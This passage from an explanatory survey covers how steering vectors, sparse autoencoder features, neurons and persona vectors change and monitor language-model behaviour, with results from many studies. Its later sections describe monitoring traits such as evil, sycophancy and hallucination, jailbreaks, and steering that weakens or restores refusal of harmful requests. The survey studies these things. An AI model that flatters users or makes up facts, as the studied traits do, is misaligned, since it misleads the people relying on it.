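If success depends mainly on the dataset, it may be predictable from the activations before steering. Braun tested this on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors were more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for matching and opposite answers were well separated along the vector.

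Changing the format of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

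SNR = |v|² / (total variance of matching activations + total variance of opposite activations)

In the toy example, the squared length of v is 4. The matching activations, (3, 4) and (1, 5), have a variance of 1 in the first number and 0.25 in the second, and the opposite activations have the same variances. These add up to 2.5, so the ratio of squared length to total variance is 1.6. If the activations did not also record the answer letter, the total variance would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 8.

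Across the real models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58 percent of the variation. The researchers also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. There, the ratio closely tracked how near the computed vector came to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector is far from the concept's true direction.

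The check takes little extra compute because it reuses the activations collected to compute the vector. But all the tests with real models were multiple-choice, so a high ratio does not guarantee that the steered model will still write well.

### Steering written text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized conversations, news stories and scientific papers. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts. The vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading difficulty as intended.

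Strengths above 2 substantially lowered the quality of the summaries. The models began to invent facts that suited the steered property, more often for sentiment than for reading difficulty. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models' summaries deteriorated only at higher strengths.

Asking for the property in the prompt had almost no effect on quality, but it gave less control than steering in small models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. With the neutral prompt and a steering vector, it was 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering had effects of about the same size.

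Combining steering with prompting gave the best balance between control and quality. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. If damage grew with the square of the strength over this whole range, a third of the strength would cause a ninth of the damage. The theory guarantees this square relationship only for small strengths, but it may explain why the combination works well.

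In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to make models write about a given concept, such as carrots, when the prompt was only something like "Tell a story". They compared CAA and two other steering methods with prompting and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example texts. They tested four models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Another language model rated the texts for fluency, presence of the concept and how well they followed the prompt. Its ratings on the first two agreed fairly well with human ratings.

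In the base models, steering that introduced the concept made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. One model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." CAA offered the best compromise among the three steering methods. In the instruction-tuned models, the text stayed fluent, but steering barely introduced the concept.

Any of three differences in method could explain why the effect was weaker than in the original results, even though Llama 2 Chat is also trained to follow instructions. Panickssery and colleagues computed their vectors from closely matched pairs and steered behaviours that the questions were about. Macocco and colleagues contrasted sentences about one concept with unrelated sentences about others, and tried to force a topic that the prompt had not mentioned. They also added their CAA vectors to the outputs of the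 attention blocks instead of directly to the residual stream.

Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts better than steering did, in line with AxBench, a benchmark that compares these approaches. But all three steering methods were better at removing toxic language. Prompts may be better for adding something to a model's output and vectors for removing something, although toxicity was the only removal task in the comparison.

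Macocco and colleagues also found that a common check on fluency can fail. Researchers often have a second model compute the perplexity of the steered text, and treat a low value as a sign of fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity did not correlate with rated fluency, partly because repetitive text is very easy to predict. The share of distinct words, which is 6 out of 10 in the carrot sentence, correlated with rated fluency at 0.81. This criticism of perplexity does not apply directly to Aparin and Gaintseva, who measured how well the steered model predicted text written by people.

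### What a vector should leave unchanged

A steering vector should change its target and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this specificity and divide it into three kinds. A vector for formal tone has general specificity if the model stays fluent and can still do unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic. It has control specificity if closely related properties, such as politeness, stay the same. It has robust specificity if those properties also stay the same in unfamiliar conditions, such as with unusual prompts.

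Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight came with some test of general specificity, two with a test of control specificity and none with a test of robust specificity. The original CAA experiments are among the eight because they included MMLU, but that test would not show whether a vector for formality also made the model more polite. Goyal and Daumé also found that vectors with a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

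It is hard to show even that steering changes a behaviour without harming a model's general abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested the seven original behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat and three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and steering direction, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while lowering scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of MMLU, a science test and a test of common sense. Raj then kept that strength and repeated the tests with new questions.

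| Budget (points) | Cases where some steering fitted the budget (of 56) | Cases that also passed the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 |

With an allowed loss of 1 point, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost abilities. None of the three cases for Llama 2 passed. Chance may explain some of these failures, because Raj required the tests to rule out a loss of more than 1 point, which is difficult with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test. The effects on behaviour depended on the vectors' directions, since random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

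The settings chosen to stay within a 3-point budget on three tests still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases. One likely reason for the larger loss is that the model has to write out a solution to each GSM8K problem, so a single wrong step can spoil the answer, whereas on the other three tests it only compares given options.

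Raj also tested three of the behaviours in free text, using 24 prompts for each and a language model to rate the replies from 0 to 4. Steering changed sycophancy as intended. The average rating fell from 2.29 to 1.35 when Raj subtracted the vector and rose to 2.77 when Raj added it. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector made the replies slightly less accurate, raising the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

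## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Researchers must choose a behaviour before they can compute a contrastive steering vector for it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations without labels, and people or language models name these features afterwards. Someone who wants a more formal tone can then look for a matching feature and increase its activation.

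### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes a model's activation x and computes how active each feature i is:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The ReLU sets negative results to zero, so most features are inactive for any one token. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its activity:

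x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) × d_i

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over many tokens,

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f_i(x) × |d_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which favours describing each activation with few features. Suppose b is zero, the activation is (3, 4.5), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with activities of 3 and 4.5, reconstruct the activation exactly and give a total loss of 7.5λ. The third direction alone, with an activity of 5, gives (3, 4). The squared error is then 0.25 and the total loss is 0.25 + 5λ, which is lower than 7.5λ whenever λ is above 0.1.

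In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so much of the computation used to train it was wasted.

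Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. There are millions of features, so a language model has to write most of the labels. Because the labels describe when a feature is active, they do not necessarily describe what the model will do when someone turns the feature up.

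### Turning a feature up or down

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add a fixed multiple of its direction to the activation, as with any other steering vector. Another way is to fix the feature's activity at a chosen value α, which researchers call clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps. They compute the reconstruction, note its error x − x̂, set the one activity to α, rebuild the activation and add the error back. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, so the result is

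new activation = x + (α − f_i(x)) × d_i

In the example, clamping the third feature at 8 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, because the feature's activity was already 5. On a token where the feature was inactive, clamping would add 8 × (0.6, 0.8). So clamping is ordinary steering with a strength that varies from token to token. Clamping a feature at zero removes its contribution.

Adding the reconstruction error back prevents a large drop in the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructions of the best sparse autoencoders then available made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Because clamping adds the error back, any harm it does comes from the edit itself.

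### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, which suggested that features might offer precise control. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

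Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy for any of the 29 features, and accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers, so they could have missed a small loss inside the range. These strength values can't be compared with those in other studies, because every method scales its directions differently.

Within the safe range, the features changed the model's answers, though not always in ways that matched their labels. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 percent. It also increased age bias by 13 percent, although the feature was not usually active in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers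 by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points.

Anthropic traces these surprises to how the features are labelled. The automated labels are based on the texts in which a feature is active, and those texts show its topic but not its role. A feature active in discussions of bias, for example, may be involved in recognising bias, expressing it or objecting to it.

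Some features were more useful. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. "Neutrality and Impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories tested, but may have slightly reduced accuracy. However, in a small follow-up experiment on abortion and immigration, prompts changed the answers about as effectively as features did, with similar side effects.

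### The Auto Steer test

Anthropic's researchers chose their features and strengths by hand. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, automates both choices. The user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny". The tool generates texts that fit the description and texts that don't, then finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them. It optimises a value for each feature and returns a short list of edits.

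Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested the tool on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 target behaviours. Most were styles, such as being humorous, concise or empathetic, but other behaviours included being persuasive and being misleading. The researchers drew three questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 171 in all, and asked the models to reason in writing before choosing an answer.

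For each behaviour, each model answered every question under four conditions: no steering, a prompt requesting the behaviour, Auto Steer, and both the prompt and Auto Steer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each model's 9,576 replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the behaviour.

| Model and condition | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
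| 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it was less accurate than the prompt, by 20 points on the smaller model and 13 points on the larger one. Compared with the unsteered models, accuracy fell by 18 and 12 points. On the smaller model, a coherence score of 2.24 means a typical reply was hard to follow.

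The prompt is a weaker baseline than it appears, because it raised the larger model's average behaviour score by only 0.02, and an instruction that changes behaviour so little is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. Several behaviours had almost no room for improvement, since answers to academic questions are already professional (4.9 out of 5 without steering) and analytical. But scores for humour and emotion started at about 1, so a prompt that reliably produced humorous and emotional replies would have raised the average noticeably. The test shows that Auto Steer reduces accuracy substantially, but not that a prompt can produce the same change in behaviour without reducing accuracy.

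The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the behaviour. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the smaller model towards concise, diplomatic or persuasive replies, its accuracy stayed near 61 percent. It fell to 33 percent for emotional replies, 32 percent for humorous ones and 25 percent for "educational and accessible" ones, which is no better than guessing. Adding the prompt to the steering raised accuracy for educational replies to 51 percent. The larger model did better on most behaviours, but its accuracy with motivational steering was only 36 percent.

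Some of these losses are failures to answer. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it gave no answer in the required format, and such replies were usually incoherent. These replies are as useless to a user as wrong answers, but they weaken the paper's claim that steering damages the reasoning itself, because a model might work out the right answer and then fail to state it properly. The same rule complicates the paper's other evidence for that claim, a correlation of 0.3 between coherence and accuracy, because incoherent replies with no answer score zero for accuracy.

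The losses are much larger than those Panickssery and colleagues found on MMLU, where steering strengths were small and the model wrote no reasoning. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at the strengths the tool selected, because customers would get those by default. They acknowledge that lower strengths might preserve more accuracy. That seems likely given the narrow safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is unclear how much of the steered behaviour would remain.

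### AxBench

A test of one product cannot show whether the fault lies with sparse autoencoders, with steering in general or with the product's settings. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods under the same conditions. It steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 at two layers each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models.

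For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies to unrelated instructions. Methods that need training examples used these 144 replies. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult and used a related word in a different sense.

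In the steering test, the models answered everyday instructions while each method steered them towards mentioning a given concept. A language model gave each reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with any zero gets 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by just repeating the concept's name. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the results on the other half.

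| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
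| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A simple difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method. Prompting steered far better than the other methods, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, presumably because the larger model was better at following instructions. Difference-of-means vectors steered slightly better than sparse autoencoder features, winning 59 percent of concept-by-concept comparisons.

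The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than nearly every other method. The two sparse autoencoder rows show a similar gap between detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve. The gain in detection means that many of the original labels must have been poor.

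Wu and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because a language model wrote their labels, which often described particular words instead of broader ideas. The difference-of-means vectors may also have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers did not compute them from closely matched pairs. With every method, stronger steering made the replies follow the instructions less well, which fits the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

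### Better labels

To test sparse autoencoders more fairly, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

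They then steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with these features and scored the replies by AxBench's rules. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but the features nearly matched it when replies were scored only on including the concept. A random sample of 100 features with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so a difference in set-up does not explain the improvement.

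The result does not establish that the features match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared them with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had published for a different and probably harder set of concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that popular topics such as baseball are easier for every method, so LoRA might have scored higher too. The comparison also favours the features by using only the 50 best pairs per forum from a very large dictionary. The experiment does show that some features steer well and can be found with a labelled dataset, but users may not find one for the concept they want.

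Skipping the check on influence hardly changed Jørgensen and Hansen's results, so the features that best predicted the tags mostly steered well too. In Wu and colleagues' AxBench, by contrast, good detection did not lead to good steering. Perhaps the results differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches, whereas Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list.

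### What steering offers that a prompt does not

Anyone who wants a modern chat model to write about baseball is better off asking it to, as Jørgensen and Hansen say. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. The case for steering has to rest on things that prompting does badly or cannot do.

One advantage of steering is that it is harder for users to get around. Wu and colleagues note that both prompts and fine-tuning can be defeated by jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A steering vector acts on every token whatever the user types. AxBench did not test this advantage, and steering can make a model much less useful. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, also made it refuse harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of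 facts and reasoning.

Steering can also correct faults that an instruction may not fix. In autumn 2026, researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them and used it to edit the model's weights, which greatly improved the model's performance. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. They improved the edit further by training the part that sets the strength. Steering can therefore raise accuracy when the behaviour it suppresses was causing the mistakes.

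Steering appeals to researchers mainly because it tests an explanation. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" produces text about baseball, the label describes something that affects the output, not just a quirk of the texts used to find the feature. Prompting the model about baseball doesn't show which part of the model represents the game. Jørgensen and Hansen add that their labelling method could work for images or brain recordings, where prompting may not be possible.

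Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the steering strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. The training was designed to produce these effects, so features from a sparse autoencoder may behave more consistently. Even so, a successful test at one strength cannot establish what a direction means at another, and tests of single features cannot show what happens when several are combined, as they are in Auto Steer's edits.

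### Steering with a model's own neurons

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and researchers adopted them because they thought a network's individual neurons were too muddled to interpret. A neuron, meaning one unit in a feed-forward block, computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. Every neuron therefore already contains a steering vector, and the model sets its strength for each token.

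Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used these vectors directly in several open models. An AI agent or a simple text search selected neurons based on the passages that activated them and what they contributed to the output. They report that the neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained methods are an uneven standard for steering, since the trained directions on AxBench scored from 0.03 to 0.54, all well below prompting. The clearest advantage of using neurons is that nobody has to train a dictionary or collect labelled examples.

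Looking at what a neuron adds, as well as what activates it, also addresses the labelling problem in the earlier studies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two contexts look unrelated, and the automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Someone steering with a neuron could still get the sign wrong. This neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so making "John" more likely would require subtracting its vector.

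The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was after each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were very strong, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the activation, and a language model sorted the replies without human checks.

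The broader claim behind this work is that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition, and that networks can be studied without first training a second model to untangle them. A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported this with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to predict, with 95 percent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text.

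inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. That is no obstacle to someone who wants to steer with one well-chosen neuron, but it is a serious one for someone who wants to read everything that went into an answer.

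## Persona vectors for monitoring and control

Persona vectors are contrastive steering vectors for character traits. A user names and describes a trait, and software computes a direction for it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method and used the same direction both to detect a trait and to change it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes their tests on the open models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

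### From a description to a vector

First, a language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions that should bring out the trait. For sycophancy, one instruction might be to agree with whatever the user believes, and its opposite to point out the user's mistakes. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge, which is another language model, scores each answer for the trait, and the software discards answers that did not follow their instruction. It averages the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers and subtracts:

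v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A persona vector is a difference of means, the kind of vector that detected concepts well but steered weakly on AxBench. It is computed from whole written answers, whereas the vectors for Llama 2 came from single answer letters.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used five pairs of instructions and 40 questions to generate 400 answers per trait. They kept an answer written to show the trait only if the judge scored it above 50 out of 100, and an answer written to avoid the trait only if it scored below 50.

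The pipeline fails if the model won't produce answers that show the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so there were none to average over.

### Reading a trait before the answer

To monitor a trait, researchers project the model's activation at the end of the prompt onto the trait's vector. Monitoring does not change the model, so it cannot lower accuracy. Anthropic tested the method with system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, which ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection, taken before the model had written anything, tended to be high when the answer that followed was evil.

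Karny and colleagues measured how well this works in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Another model wrote 25 system prompts per trait, five for each of five levels of intensity. The correlations between the requested level and the projection, converted from the paper's R² values, were 0.85 to 0.95 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. They were about 0.75 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.58 for hallucination. Karny and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best layer, which probably inflates the figures slightly. The figures also compare the projection only with the level the prompt requested, not with the chatbot's later behaviour.

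They then had 80 people design chatbots for emotional support, and showed half of them a chart of their chatbot's predicted traits. The chart increased trust in the chatbot but did not change how often people revised their prompts. Some of the extra trust may have been misplaced, because the chart's hallucination score only weakly predicted actual hallucination.

Monitoring may also work worst when people need it most, after a user has talked the model into a different role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait vectors while models played different characters and found that models encode the same trait differently depending on the character, so probes vary in how well they work. A vector computed from the ordinary assistant may therefore miss a trait when the model is playing someone else.

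### Predicting what training will do

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can change its character more generally. In one of the original experiments, a model trained on data containing wrong answers to mathematics problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. The researchers' summary post, also titled *Persona vectors*, reports that such changes correlate strongly with shifts in activations along the matching vectors. In *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil replies raised its average projection onto the evil vector by 5.7.

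The vectors can also help to predict these changes before training. For each training example, one compares the reply in the data with the reply the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · (activation for the training reply − activation for the model's own reply)

Suppose v has length 1, the training reply has a projection of 5, and the model's own reply has a projection of 2. The difference is 3, so training on this example would probably strengthen the trait. If the model's own reply also had a projection of 5, training on the example would do little to strengthen the trait.

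Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this measure to select conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Models trained on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed it. Some flagged examples looked harmless. For instance, replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

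In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared projection difference with influence functions, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate how each training example affects a model. For 1,000 examples, projection difference took 142 seconds and influence functions 1,161. A simpler version of projection difference, which leaves out the model's own replies, took 57 seconds. The projection methods identified harmful examples better than influence functions when the data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable for mistakes in school mathematics, where the simpler version sometimes failed completely.

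On a real dataset of conversations, the simpler version worked best. Training a base model on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5 percent of examples ranked safest using the vector gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil scores are small, but filtering did not reduce measured ability.

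### Steering after training or during it

If a model has already picked up an unwanted trait, engineers can subtract that trait's persona vector while the model generates text. Anthropic reports that this reversed the unwanted changes but could lower MMLU scores. The alternative is preventative steering, in which engineers counterintuitively add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

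Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 2 onto the evil vector, but a projection of 5 would best fit evil training text. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces the extra 3 itself. If engineers add 3 during training, the projection is already 5, so training doesn't change the weights to raise it, and it returns to 2 when they remove the vector. If they add 5, the projection rises to 7, and training lowers the model's own contribution from 2 to 0.

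The overshoot seems to matter in practice. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on strongly evil replies, which gave it an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Adding the vector during training reduced this score to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. But the training text was easiest to predict at strength 0.75, and at strength 2 it was harder to predict than with no vector. After training at strength 2, the model's own projection was 7.0 lower than before training.

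Another of their experiments shows that this explanation is incomplete. At every layer, they deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector, without adding any vector. The model's evil score still reached 89.6, compared with 90.0 when the signal was intact, so the model can learn the trait without being pushed along that direction. The direction still matters, because reversing that part of the signal prevented the trait, with a score of 0.5.

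### What MMLU misses

Preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU in the original experiments. *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tested the method on a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on these facts from 6 to 93 percent, but learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to make up facts.

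Steering the finished model back to its original level of hallucination cut accuracy on the new facts that training was meant to teach to 37 percent and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Steering during training reached the same level of hallucination with 79 percent accuracy and preserved the MMLU score. Steering during training was clearly better, but it still lost 14 points of accuracy on the new facts.

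Grant and colleagues found that steering can also keep a model from learning a harmless habit. They rewrote the evil training replies in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write in capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also reduced the share of capital letters from 99.4 to 50.8 percent. Higher strengths blocked both almost completely.

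The method can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models at a range of steering strengths. Within each series, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. But as they increased the strength of the hallucination vector from 0 to 3, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 61.0 to 22.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hallucination training data had apparently weakened refusal, and the vector may have counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be due to chance.

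In the same tests, hallucination itself stayed at 70 percent or higher in every model. Chen and Arditi had brought it back to its original level, perhaps because they steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. The training data also differed, and training on new facts probably encourages hallucination less than training on replies written to show it.

### Thirty-six vectors, alone and together

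Most of this evidence concerns a few traits, one at a time. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (July 2026) applied the persona vector pipeline to 36 writing styles, using the same Qwen and Llama models as the original work. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to maximize the style while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above.

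Even on the short questions used to compute the vectors, steering toward some styles barely produced them or made the text incoherent. Formal tone and bullet points worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format worked badly. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that because a vector acts on every token, it suits styles that affect the whole text better than styles that matter only in certain places, such as the ends of lines.

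They then used the vectors on 125 summarization tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, although tweet style became stronger. The scoring may explain part of the change, because one judge rated the short answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

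They tried combining two vectors by adding them after removing any overlap, adding them at different layers, averaging them, and scaling them to equal length before averaging. The table shows the results on the short questions, where a single vector had given average style scores of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method for combining two vectors | Qwen: change in style score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in style score | Llama: coherence |
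|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap and add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, averaged at layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles by at least 15 points, and only the equal-length methods kept coherence above 75. On summaries and emails, the styles weakened further as the researchers added a third and fourth vector. With four vectors, most methods averaged zero or below on the style scale from −2 to 2. The text also became incoherent, except with the equal-length methods, where coherence rose slightly.

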